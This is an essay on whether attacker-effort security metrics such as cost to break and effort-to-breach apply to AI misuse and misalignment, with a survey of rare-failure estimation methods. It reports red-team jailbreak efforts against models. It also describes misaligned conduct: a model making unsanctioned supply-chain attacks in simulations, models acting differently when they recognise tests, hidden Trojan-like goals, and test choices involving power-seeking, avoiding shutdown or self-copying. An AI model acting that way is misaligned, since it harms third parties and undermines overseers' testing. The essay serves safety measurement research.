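# Whether attacker-effort metrics apply to AI misalignment as well as misuse

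## What cost to break measures and what it assumes

Cost to break measures a computer system's security as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it. This gives software buyers a number for a quality they otherwise have to take on trust. AI developers and government testers now report a very similar measure for AI models, which is the hours of expert work or the dollars needed to get past a model's safeguards. These figures describe resistance to an outsider who is trying to cause harm. But harm can also begin with the model, or with an unlucky combination of circumstances in everyday use, and it is much less clear that effort figures are informative about such failures.

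Misuse is harm that a person causes by deliberately getting a model to help. The red team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, plays the part of such a person. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a session in which the team wanted instructions for a lethal mixture. The model declined, so the testers sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it produced a list of materials and a recipe. A technique that gets past a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each.

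Misalignment is harmful or unintended conduct that no one asked for and that comes from the model's own goals or dispositions. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulations in which testers told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. The model attacked targets outside the exercise through software that other people's systems depend on, and it did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. An alignment audit systematically investigates whether a model has undesired goals or behaviors. The institute published work of this kind in November 2025 on three of Anthropic's Claude models, one of which was unreleased when the institute examined it.

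OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, makes the same division. In one risk pathway, a malicious actor uses Astra to attack well-defended systems. In the other, Astra itself causes cyber harm by acting without authorization.

### Schechter's definition

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed the cost to break metric to solve a commercial problem. Buyers understood the benefit of owning a firewall but could not tell which of two complex products was more secure, so developers earned little by improving security. Counting security features did not help, because competitors quickly copied them. Cryptographers already estimated what an adversary would have to spend to break a cipher with the cheapest current tools and the best known techniques, and Schechter wanted the same kind of estimate for software in general.

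A cost-to-break figure is useful because it lets a defender compare what an attacker would spend with what they would gain. Schechter's example is a system that costs at least $1,000 to break. One might call it strong enough to protect $100 from an adversary who wants money, since the thief would lose $900. A footnote adds that the thief must not be able to spread the cost over ten or more thefts, since ten thefts of $100 would recover the $1,000.

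That condition is hard to meet for a program that thousands of organizations install. Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, worked out what a flaw is worth to a thief who can use it on one victim after another. Let L be the loot from a successful theft, s the chance that an attack succeeds, c the chance of conviction and F the punishment in dollars. Each theft then brings in sL − cF on average. Let d be the chance that any one use exposes the flaw, so that the manufacturer patches it and the spree ends. The thief can expect 1/d thefts before that happens, and the flaw is worth

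E = (sL − cF) / d.

In an invented example, each theft has an 80% chance of yielding $1,000, a 1% chance of a $20,000 punishment and a 5% chance of exposing the flaw. A single theft then brings in $600 on average, and the flaw is worth $12,000. Theft becomes unprofitable only when finding and exploiting a flaw costs more than $12,000, which is twelve times what any one victim stands to lose. Under the formula, defenders who cannot make their software harder to break can still halve the flaw's value by doubling the chance of noticing each use.

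Nobody can determine the cost to break by inspecting the product, so Schechter proposed buying flaws to see what they cost. Suppose a firm offers $5,000 for the first working exploit against a program, and a tester sells it one. A criminal could have bought the same exploit from the tester for the same price, so the cost to break is at most $5,000, and probably less. To establish a lower bound, a developer offers a fixed reward for every distinct flaw in its own program, repairs each one, and continues until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than the reward would have had good reason to do so and keep the difference. When no one does, the developer can claim that the cost to break is at least as high as the reward.

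The upper bound is more reliable than the lower bound because a single sale establishes it. The lower bound is inferred from a reward going unclaimed, which is informative only if capable people knew of the reward, looked for a flaw, and had no better offer. Ozment (2004) states in *Bug Auctions* that the argument works for a "rational, risk-neutral criminal", who would rather take the reward than run the legal risks of an attack that brings in the same money. Ozment also notes that an unclaimed reward only approximates the cost to break, because a tester must also cover transaction costs and risks. A producer will not hear about flaws that are worth more than the reward on the black market or to a finder who decides to use them.

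### Six hours for a universal jailbreak

For AI models, the flaw is a jailbreak, and the effort is usually measured in expert time. AISI's researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including scenarios in which the model carries out several steps as an agent. The Star also reported six hours in May 2026. OpenAI later updated its safety system several times, so the figure applies to the version that AISI broke.

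Older safeguards took less time to break. Drawing on the AISI red team's work, Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that some models took ten minutes to break and models six months newer took seven hours. This is consistent with the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which found a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models six months apart. The British government's announcement of the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, added that every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way. Other sources measure effort in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), for example, reports that two of four models were broken for under $300 each.

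In Schechter's terms, the six hours are an upper bound, since AISI got in and took about that long with its skill and access. The figure also comes from a single search, whereas the definition concerns the expected cost. A second team starting afresh might have needed two hours or twenty.

Even so, the figure is informative about misuse, because a person who wants a model's help with a break-in has to do this work or get the result from someone who did. Ten minutes of resistance stops people who give up at the first refusal. Needing six hours of an expert's time stops many more, and it gives the developer a chance to notice, since OpenAI reviews accounts that keep probing for prohibited help and can restrict or ban them. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of this type, and it aims to make discovering one take "considerable time and effort". A figure in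 hours measures progress toward that aim. The figure also seems to depend more on defensive work than on anything else. Davies found only a weak correlation between a model's general capability and its resistance to jailbreaks, and reported five hours for biological misuse against ten minutes for other harmful content.

The figure leaves out reuse. One person can find a universal jailbreak and many can use it, as with a flaw in widely installed software. Six hours of effort may produce a thousand harmful answers, so Schechter's footnote about spreading the cost applies in full.

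### Five assumptions

To get from "experts needed six hours" to a judgment about how safe the model is, one has to assume five things:

1. Someone is searching for the flaw.
2. The searcher pays for the search and weighs the cost against a gain.
3. The failure happens only if someone finds the flaw.
4. The tester's cost resembles the attacker's.
5. The system treats the tester and the attacker alike.

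Misuse meets these conditions tolerably well, though in places less well than theft does.

Cost to break assumes a searcher, because a cost is always a cost to somebody. As Schechter put it, "Omnipotent adversaries don't break into systems, people do." Schechter and Smith compared a computer system to a fish, whose security depends on how many people choose to go fishing and what equipment they have. The comparison works well for theft, but it doesn't cover a system that fails when nobody is attacking it.

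Cost to break measures safety when it is weighed against the attacker's expected gain. Schechter and Smith assumed that thieves do not stage attacks on which they expect to lose money, and they contrasted thieves with terrorists. Their assumption about thieves fits poorly with some of the AI misuse that worries developers most, because it is not done for profit. OpenAI's planning for biological and chemical threats covers lone attackers, non-state groups and state programs, and few of these would call off an attack because it would lose money. A high cost to break can still stop them, but only if it exceeds what they can spend. The defender then has to estimate the attacker's budget, which is harder than estimating what a thief would gain.

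A flaw in a mail program can sit in every copy for ten years and do no damage until somebody finds it, so making flaws harder to find makes theft rarer. Jailbreaks are mostly similar, because a sequence of prompts that defeats the safeguards is harmless until somebody sends it. Many other failures happen without anyone discovering a flaw. A bearing wears out whether or not anyone is looking for its weak spot, and engineers who study such failures count hours of operation rather than the hours a security tester would spend searching.

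Schechter's upper bound also assumes that breaking the system costs the tester and the criminal the same amount, which is often untrue in AI testing. For tests of its biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI non-public safeguard prototypes, versions of the model without certain guardrails, and access to the reasoning of its internal monitoring models. It also switched off some mitigations and enforcement for parts of the work. Testers with that much help ought to get in faster than an outsider would, so their hours probably understate the effort an attacker would need, which is a tolerable error for a defender. Testing can also overstate that effort if the testers have a week and the outsiders have a year. Results for GPT-6 Astra show how much the findings depend on who does the testing. Four private red-teaming organizations, with more visibility than ordinary users get, found no jailbreak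 that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches, which could draw on the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits, though OpenAI did not state whether these would have met the same criteria.

Packaged software easily meets the last assumption, because the copy in the laboratory and the copy at the bank run the same code. AI services already depart from it. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts that it assesses as higher risk, so a suspected attacker and a trusted tester may face different behavior from the same model. This does little harm to the metric, because the developer designed the difference, knows whether it makes attacks easier or harder, and can turn it on or off for a test. But if the model behaved better whenever it detected signs of a test, the measured cost to break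 might describe only its behavior during tests.

Two kinds of failure put these assumptions in serious doubt. The first is the rare situation in ordinary use where a model that behaves well almost everywhere meets an unusual combination of circumstances and does something harmful. Nobody is searching for the flaw, the user who triggers it makes no effort to find it and has nothing to gain, and the harm occurs before anyone knows the flaw exists. The second is conduct that comes from the model's own goals. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes harmful cyber actions that the model starts by itself, without a malicious user. The company relies on alignment to guard against these, backed by safeguards that detect and contain what the model does, so how hard the model is to jailbreak is not relevant. OpenAI also cautions that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that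 the model is reliable across settings. In this second case, only the auditors are searching, and the model may act differently once it recognizes them.

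## Effort as the security counterpart of time to failure

In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, a group of reliability and security researchers, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), asked whether ordinary computer security could be measured as well as reliability, nine years before Schechter proposed buying flaws to see what they cost. They began by criticizing the Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's criteria for grading computer systems. The grades reflected how extensive a system's safeguards were. A higher grade might well go with fewer break-ins, but nobody could work out from the grade how often intruders would get in. Reliability engineers had a better measure, the probability that a system will run for a stated time without failing. To find an equivalent for security, the group had to decide which failures an attacker's effort can explain, and the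 same decision comes up for AI models.

### From failure to breach

In reliability theory, a program receives inputs from a very large set of possible inputs. A fault corresponds to a subset of that set, and the program fails whenever it receives an input from the subset. The usage environment determines which inputs the program receives and therefore how often it fails, so the same program can be reliable in one office and unreliable in another.

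Littlewood and colleagues translated each of these terms. A failure becomes a security breach, which is any event in which the system's behavior departs from its security requirements. They didn't tie this definition to a written specification, because the specification may itself be wrong, so they also counted events that violate reasonable expectations nobody wrote down. A fault becomes a vulnerability. The usage environment becomes the population of attackers and what they do, together with the system's normal operation. They defined attacks broadly enough to include bribing staff and tampering with the design before the system exists.

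Time was the hardest term to translate from reliability to security. In reliability it stands for the stress on a system, so engineers choose the unit carefully. For software they usually count the hours a program runs. For a nuclear reactor's protection system they may count how often the reactor needs it, since frequent emergencies do not make the protection system worse. These units work because an accidental fault can cause a failure whenever the system is in use.

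A deliberate breach, by contrast, needs an attacker, so ten years without a breach may mean that a system is strong, or only that it held nothing worth stealing. Littlewood and colleagues therefore replaced time with the attacker's effort, which includes money, hours, skill and experience. Effort also includes work done away from the target, such as practising on a different system. It can also include a bribe, which is hard to describe in terms of time because a larger bribe is more likely to succeed, but the attacker pays it all at once.

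### The effort-to-breach distribution

Let E be the effort that the next breach will take. Nobody knows it in advance, so it is a random variable, and its distribution is the effort-to-breach distribution. The security function is

R(e) = P(E > e),

the probability that the system withstands an attack on which someone spends an amount e. It is 1 when nobody has spent anything, and it falls as e grows. In these terms, Schechter's cost to break is roughly the average of E for whoever can break in most cheaply, and AISI's six hours for GPT-5.5 are a single draw from the distribution.

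The shape of the curve matters as much as its average. If f is the probability density of E, then

h(e) = f(e) / R(e)

is the hazard rate, the chance of a breach per further unit of effort for an attacker who has already spent e without success. Reliability engineers often assume that the corresponding rate for failures is a constant λ, which makes the probability of survival an exponential curve, e^(−λt). They have a good reason, because each new input has about the same small chance of hitting a fault, however long the program has been running.

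The hazard of a breach may not stay constant as an attacker spends effort. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, so the hazard should fall as they work down the list, but they also learn about the system as they go, which should make it rise. Littlewood and colleagues thought these effects might cancel out and leave a roughly exponential distribution, but they regarded this as a question for experiment. They also asked whether R(e) has to reach zero. Some systems might survive unlimited effort, in which case the average effort to breach is infinite and there is no finite cost to break.

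It is also hard to add up the efforts of several attackers. If they act independently and the hazard is constant, only their total effort matters, so a thousand people who spend an hour each are as dangerous as one person who spends a thousand hours. Littlewood and colleagues called this assumption "very naïve". A thousand beginners may all try the same few tricks, so much of their effort would be duplicated.

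AI researchers have recently adopted much the same mathematics. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents (models that act through software tools) by having an automated attacker try to make them carry out harmful tasks. For each task, the attacker could try up to ten strategies, with up to ten conversational turns for each. The researchers recorded the first strategy that succeeded, or infinity if none did. The probability that the attacker has not succeeded after s strategies is R(e), with effort counted in strategies. They also added up the probabilities that the attacker had succeeded by the first strategy, by the second, and so on up to the tenth. This total distinguishes between two models that the attacker defeats equally often within ten strategies but at different speeds.

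In their results for one model, Qwen3-Next, the gains from extra effort shrank quickly. The average score for carrying out the harmful tasks was 35.1 when the researchers simply asked, 67.8 when the attacker could try up to five strategies, and 72.7 with up to ten. This flattening is consistent with the falling hazard that Littlewood and colleagues predicted, but it would also appear if the hazard for each task were constant, because the easier tasks drop out early and leave the harder ones. An entry of infinity means only that ten strategies were not enough, so it doesn't show whether R(e) ever reaches zero.

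### From effort to a yearly risk

The owner of a system usually wants to know the chance of a breach this year, which can't be calculated from R(e) alone because it also depends on how much effort attackers spend. Suppose the hazard is constant and a breach takes 100 hours of attack on average. If attackers spend ten hours a year on the system, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. If they spend 300 hours on the same system, it is 1 − e^(−3), or about 95%.

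The yearly risk thus depends on two random processes: how breaches occur as effort accumulates, and how effort accumulates over time. Littlewood and colleagues studied only the first, because data on the second are hard to get and vary between applications. They also thought it more natural to treat security as the ability to resist a given amount of effort than to average over everything attackers might do. In principle, reliability also involves two processes, since failures depend on load and load varies over time. Engineers can usually ignore this because running time is a good enough stand-in for load.

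*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer might handle both stages for AI misuse. Each member of a red team tries to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards, which produces a curve relating hours spent to requests fulfilled. When a tester does something that would have led to a ban, the developer adds the time it would take to get around the ban. The developer then estimates how long novices would persist, where a novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Combining the curves with this estimate gives the expected harm with the model available, and subtracting the expected harm without it gives the risk the model adds.

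The estimate of the novices' persistence is the less reliable half of this calculation. A red team can measure its own hours, but estimates of how many people would spend a month on, say, a biological attack have to rely largely on expert judgment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise acknowledges that red teaming can quantify how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

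### Trying to measure effort

Some of the same researchers soon tried to observe the first stage directly. In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) let final-year engineering students at Chalmers University of Technology attack a network of 22 workstations and a file server while other people kept using it. The students had ordinary accounts and a strong interest in computers, but they were not professional intruders. Over seven weeks, 13 students submitted 37 reports of attacks and 25 of breaches, almost half of them in the first few days.

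The researchers had hoped to express each attack as a single amount of effort but found no way to do it. One student knew a method existed but had to search manuals to learn how it worked, and so spent much longer on it than most of the others, who just tried it at a workstation. Some ran publicly available software on many machines at once. It is unclear how many working hours a day of computing on 22 workstations equals, or how to count the work of the software's author. The students also underreported the time they spent planning and disagreed about what counted as one attack. Several lost interest once they had full control of the server, so there was little data on the harder breaches.

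Effort fitted one group of attacks especially badly. In what Olovsson and colleagues called "dormant" attacks, the attacker sets a trap and waits for another user to spring it. The attacker's main work is over once the trap is set, and whether the attack succeeds on a given day depends on what other people are doing. The researchers suggested that a measure of exposure to such attacks might have to account for normal use of the system, which would bring back the variable that effort was supposed to replace.

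Later experiments gave more encouraging results. *Security Evaluation of a PC Network based on Intrusion Experiments* (1995) describes one, run partly to improve data collection, in which undergraduates with little security expertise attacked a server through ordinary personal computers. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) draws on several such experiments and concludes that attackers go through three phases. They first learn about the system, then try standard attacks, and finally have to invent new ones. Breaches are unlikely in the learning phase, and the companion article *Security intrusion process* (1997) attributes any that occur then to "pure luck". They are considerably more likely in the standard phase and less likely again in the innovative one. Within the standard phase, the times between breaches seemed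 to follow an exponential distribution, so methods designed for component failures might apply.

That finding covers only people who are already attacking and still have known methods to try. The experimenters recruited the attackers, so the data don't measure how often attackers turn up. The finding also may not apply well to the expert figures for AI models. Developers train their models and filters against known jailbreaks, so a team that needs six hours probably spends much of that time in the innovative phase. Jonsson and Olovsson expected few successes in that phase and did not report an exponential pattern for it.

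Verendel (2009) judged the whole field more harshly in *Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis*, a survey of work published between 1981 and 2008. It was unclear whether most of the methods produced valid numbers, because researchers had seldom tested them against data from systems in operation. Many of the methods' assumptions came from other fields, with little evidence that they held for security.

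Automated testing of AI models removes one of the obstacles the Chalmers researchers faced. Talokar and colleagues could run the same attacker against one task after another, so their units of effort were comparable and they never had to convert skill into hours. But their curve describes only that attacker, and a human expert or a better program would produce a different one.

### Accidental and intentional

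Littlewood and colleagues did not want to explain every breach in terms of effort. They distinguished how a fault gets into a system from how it causes a failure, and either can be accidental or intentional. This gives four classes, shown below with an example of each.

| | Accidental failure | Intentional failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Accidental fault** | An unusual but innocent input makes a program expose a private file | An intruder exploits a programmer's mistake |
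| **Intentional fault** | An ordinary user unknowingly sets off hidden malicious code | An intruder uses a secret entrance that an accomplice built in |

Jailbreaks belong mostly in the top right cell, because the developer did not mean to leave the weakness and someone exploits it on purpose. A few arguably belong lower down, because Littlewood and colleagues also counted faults from deliberate trade-offs as intentional, though not malicious. For example, a developer who relaxes a model's refusals so that it stops rejecting legitimate requests may knowingly accept a few more jailbreaks.

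The rare failure in everyday use belongs in the top left cell, where nobody intended either the flaw or the harm. For everything in the left-hand column, Littlewood and colleagues recommended existing reliability methods, which use time as the variable. They then excluded accidental breaches from the rest of their analysis. They had to, because when nobody is attacking, e is zero and R(0) is 1, so the security function gives a model a perfect score however often it harms its ordinary users.

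The bottom row was harder to handle. Its standard example is the Trojan horse, a program with a hidden malicious function. The attacker does the work of inserting the function before the system is in operation, and Littlewood and colleagues judged that any effort to trigger it later is "likely to be trivial". Measuring resistance at the moment of failure would therefore reveal almost nothing about the danger. They suggested separately estimating the probability that a system contains no such flaws, as a measure of how secure the development process was.

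Jonsson, Andersson and Asmussen's *An Attempt to Quantitative Modelling of Behavioural Security* shows how one might do the calculation when the trigger is unknown. Its example is a gatekeeper program that controls access to secret files and normally starts letting everyone in about once in 10,000 hours. If there is a 5% chance that someone has replaced the program with a Trojan horse that does so after 20 hours on average, the expected operating time before such a leak falls from 10,000 hours to 7,281, on a measure that also allows for other kinds of breakdown. The drop depends on how likely the hidden function is to exist and how soon it acts, not on the attacker's effort.

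The average is rather misleading, since it describes neither program. The owner has either a sound program or one that will probably leak within days. Jonsson and colleagues also admitted that having the Trojan horse go off at random was unrealistic, because a particular date or event would normally activate it.

A model with harmful goals of its own resembles a Trojan horse in some ways. It may work normally for a long time and then do damage when its users happen to trigger it. GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in AISI's simulations without coaxing, so there was no attacker's effort to measure at that point. But nobody plants such a model's goals on purpose. If a saboteur corrupts a model's training data to create a hidden behavior, the result is a true Trojan horse, and the developer can make the sabotage harder by vetting data and staff. A goal that emerges from ordinary training takes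 no effort from an adversary, so the developer has no such effort to increase.

It is also unclear which column such a model belongs in. The user did not intend the harm, which suggests treating it as an accidental failure and using reliability methods. But those methods work best when inputs arrive independently of where the faults lie, and a model that waits for a favorable moment would violate that condition. One could instead call the failure intentional because the model is pursuing a goal. However, Littlewood and colleagues had in mind an attacker who acts on the system and spends effort to overcome its resistance. A system that is itself acting may meet no resistance until it reaches safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring or limits on its access.

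## Rare failures that no one searches for

Littlewood and colleagues recommended the methods of reliability engineering for unintended failures. These methods measure how often a system fails in use, and a small programming task shows why they suit AI models too. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, had a language model complete a function that compares two secret strings without revealing anything through its running time. The model nearly always wrote the secure comparison, but very occasionally it wrote a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. A programmer who gets that version has done nothing to provoke it and may put it into a product without noticing.

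Users can trigger rare failures during ordinary use without looking for them. Together, they send a model far more inputs than a testing team can, and each input could trigger a failure. The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by exposure, measured in queries, tasks or hours of use. Doubling the effort needed to find a flaw therefore helps users only if it also makes the failure less frequent.

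### Rate times exposure

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a thousand good answers and then a bad one. The elicitation probability of an input is the chance that one sampled answer shows the behavior in question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 3.1 8B. Only 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer when the model always used its most probable next word, but 74% produced at least one when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

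Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, combine the elicitation probabilities of n queries, p₁ to pₙ, into an aggregate risk. This is the chance that the behavior appears at least once if the model answers each query once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Each bracket is the chance that one query causes no failure, and the product of the brackets is the chance that none of the queries does. If each of the n queries has the same small probability p of causing a failure, the product is close to e^(−np). This is the exponential survival curve that reliability engineers use, with queries in place of hours of running time.

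Suppose a model misbehaves once in 10 million queries and answers a billion queries a day. It will misbehave about 100 times a day. If the developer tests it on 100,000 queries before release, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1%.

The expected number of failures and the chance of at least one are close only when both are small. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and treat the two quantities as equal in a footnote. The model would produce one harmful output a day on average, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, because some days would have several and 37% would have none.

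Real inputs also vary enormously in risk. Angell and colleagues had a model reword harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. They estimated that a different model, Phi-4, had a five-in-a-trillion chance of giving a harmful answer to one offensive question, but a 1.5-in-a-thousand chance for the riskiest rewording. A handful of inputs can therefore account for nearly all the risk. If 999,990 queries each have a one-in-a-billion chance of failure and ten have a one-in-ten chance, the chance of at least one failure is about 65%, and almost all of it comes from the ten.

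The aggregate risk formula treats queries as independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes the same assumption when it multiplies query volume by failure probability, and calls the result a first-order approximation. Dependence between failures doesn't change their average number, but it can greatly change their timing. A faulty update that reaches every copy of an agent at once might cause no failures for a year and then a million in an hour. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the assumption also fails in long agentic work, where one task affects the next through memory or tools. For such work, it may be better to count whole projects than single messages.

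### What a clean test shows

A test without failures gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent trials is about e^(−Np), which falls to 5% when Np reaches 3. After N trials without a failure, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Even a test with no failures often sets only a weak limit on the failure rate. After 100,000 queries without a failure, the rate could still be 3 in 100,000, which means 30,000 failures a day at a billion queries a day. The developer would need 30 million failure-free trials to show that the rate is below one in 10 million, and three billion, or three days of the service's entire traffic, to show that the service will average less than one failure a day.

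Safety reports do not always give such limits. Reichherzer and colleagues point out that the GPT-6 Astra system card reports a share of 0.0% for attempts to circumvent an automatic review. They also cite a study that found no cheating on a grading task in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. By the rule of three, that model could still cheat as often as about once in every 930 runs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports zeros better. For models that made no errors on a set of mathematics problems at an evaluation size of one million, it gives an error rate between zero and 5.3 in a million. The rule of three, which allows a 5% chance of being wrong, would give an upper limit of 3 in a million. The same calculation gives 5.3 in a million if the allowed chance is 0.5%.

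In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson used similar arithmetic to show how little even an enormous amount of testing can achieve. He imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which shows up on average once in a billion hours. Paddy, who wants to break into an army computer that runs the product, can test it for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the computer, has 10 million hours of testing a year.

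Together, the million bugs show up about once every 1,000 hours. In a year Paddy finds one bug and Brian finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so the chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug is also about 1%. Anderson gave Brian 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance, which do not follow from his inputs, but the corrected figures strengthen his point. He also expected Brian to find Paddy's bug within ten years, but the chance of that is only about 10%.

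Paddy is an attacker, but his motive doesn't affect the calculation. He finds bugs by running the product, at the same hourly rate as ordinary users, who together have far more hours than Brian. If ten million people use the product for 1,000 hours a year each, they will hit bugs about ten million times a year, and a year of Brian's repairs will lower that number by only 1%. Yet one person would have to run the product for more than 100,000 years to expect to hit any particular bug. If an AI model also has many separate ways to fail, a developer who knows the rate of one misbehavior knows only a small part of the total failure rate.

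### Replaying real conversations

A failure rate depends on the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs and situations that a model encounters in real use, so the most direct way to estimate the rate is to test the model on that mix. OpenAI does this before releasing a model by replaying past conversations. Its researchers delete the older model's reply, have the new model write another, and count how often the new replies show each kind of misbehavior.

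According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, OpenAI tried this with four GPT-5-series models and about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they had access to data from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. Part of this accuracy was easy to achieve because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. The simulation was more accurate than an assumption of no change in only three of the nine categories where the rate had changed by less than a factor of 1.5, but in eight of the eleven where it had changed by more.

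OpenAI's deployment simulation cannot measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, according to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). At a billion messages a day, a behavior just below that rate would occur almost 5,000 times a day.

### Forecasting from near misses

Jones and colleagues try to get below such a floor by studying near misses. Even if a thousand test inputs all produce acceptable answers, some come closer to failure than others, and their elicitation probabilities show how close. The researchers estimate these by sampling many answers to each input or, when the behavior is one specific answer, by reading off the probability that the model assigns to it. They then convert each probability p into an elicitation score,

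ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p and has no upper or lower limit.

They expect a simple pattern among the highest scores because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of inputs that score above ψ. If the extremes follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three standard forms, then log S(ψ) is close to a straight line, aψ + b, once ψ is high enough. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The score that only one input in n exceeds is then

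Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a,

and reversing the formula for ψ turns this score back into a probability.

Suppose one test input in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^(−6), and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^(−4). This tenfold step in rarity multiplies the size of the exponent by two-thirds, from 6 to 4. On the fitted line, each further tenfold step does the same, giving 2.67 for one input in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 deployment inputs should then produce the behavior about 1.7% of the time, although the riskiest inputs in a test of 1,000 did so only about once in 10,000 tries.

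Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Their forecasts of aggregate risk were less accurate, typically off by a factor of about 20 with 1,000 test queries, compared with about 300 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

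Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* includes an experiment on misaligned actions that is closer to ordinary use, because nobody in it is trying to provoke bad behavior. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, for assistants with various personalities in fields such as sales and medicine. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered questions with two options, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. In one example, the model chooses between creating new policies, which counts as seeking power, and analyzing the existing ones.

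The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller on questions for which no system prompt in the test set had pushed that probability above one half, where the errors were 0.14 and 0.18. Developers would most need forecasts for these questions. The method was much better than the simpler one at forecasting how often a system prompt would lead the model to give the misaligned answer. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

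These results come from fairly small sets of artificial multiple-choice questions, and Jones and colleagues caution that the answers might not reflect what a model does on more open-ended prompts. A model that picks "create new policies" from two options might never propose it in ordinary use, and one that picks the harmless option might still overstep when it has tools and a deadline. The largest deployments in their experiments were also at most a thousand times the size of the test, whereas a day of a billion queries is a million times the size of a 1,000-query test.

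The method also assumes that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will often represent future ones, but acknowledge that users may put models to new uses as capabilities improve. Even a test set drawn from the right distribution can miss a rare kind of input. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes an experiment in which an especially dangerous kind of prompt makes up 0.32% of the total. A test set of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. The line is then fitted only to common prompts, even though the worst failure in deployment comes from the rare kind.

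Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, where the risk was that a reply would begin with an offensive word. It underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. Angell and colleagues had better results with a related forecast, but on an easier test. They divided 25 rewordings of each request at random into a test set and a deployment set, so nearly every request in the deployment set closely resembled one in the test set. An accident that depends on an unusual combination of circumstances may not resemble anything in the test set.

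Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing a model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They took a small model that was supposed to guard a password and fine-tuned it so that its highest risk scores fell closer to a straight line. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks rarer. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply.

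### Making rare failures common

Another approach is to make the failure artificially common and then correct for that. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) calls the general problem low probability estimation. The task is to estimate the chance of a particular output, given a precisely defined mix of inputs, even when that output is too rare to turn up in a sample.

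Their more accurate methods use importance sampling. The researcher draws inputs from an altered mix in which the output is more common, and counts each occurrence for less. If an input x has probability p(x) in the original mix and q(x) in the altered one, an occurrence on x counts as p(x)/q(x). If x is 1,000 times more common in the altered mix, each occurrence on it counts as one-thousandth of an occurrence.

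Their other approach, activation extrapolation, can be used without anyone seeing the rare output. In its main version, the researcher records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs as though they were independent. 65,000 records yield more than four billion combinations, and the researcher can calculate how many of them would produce the output.

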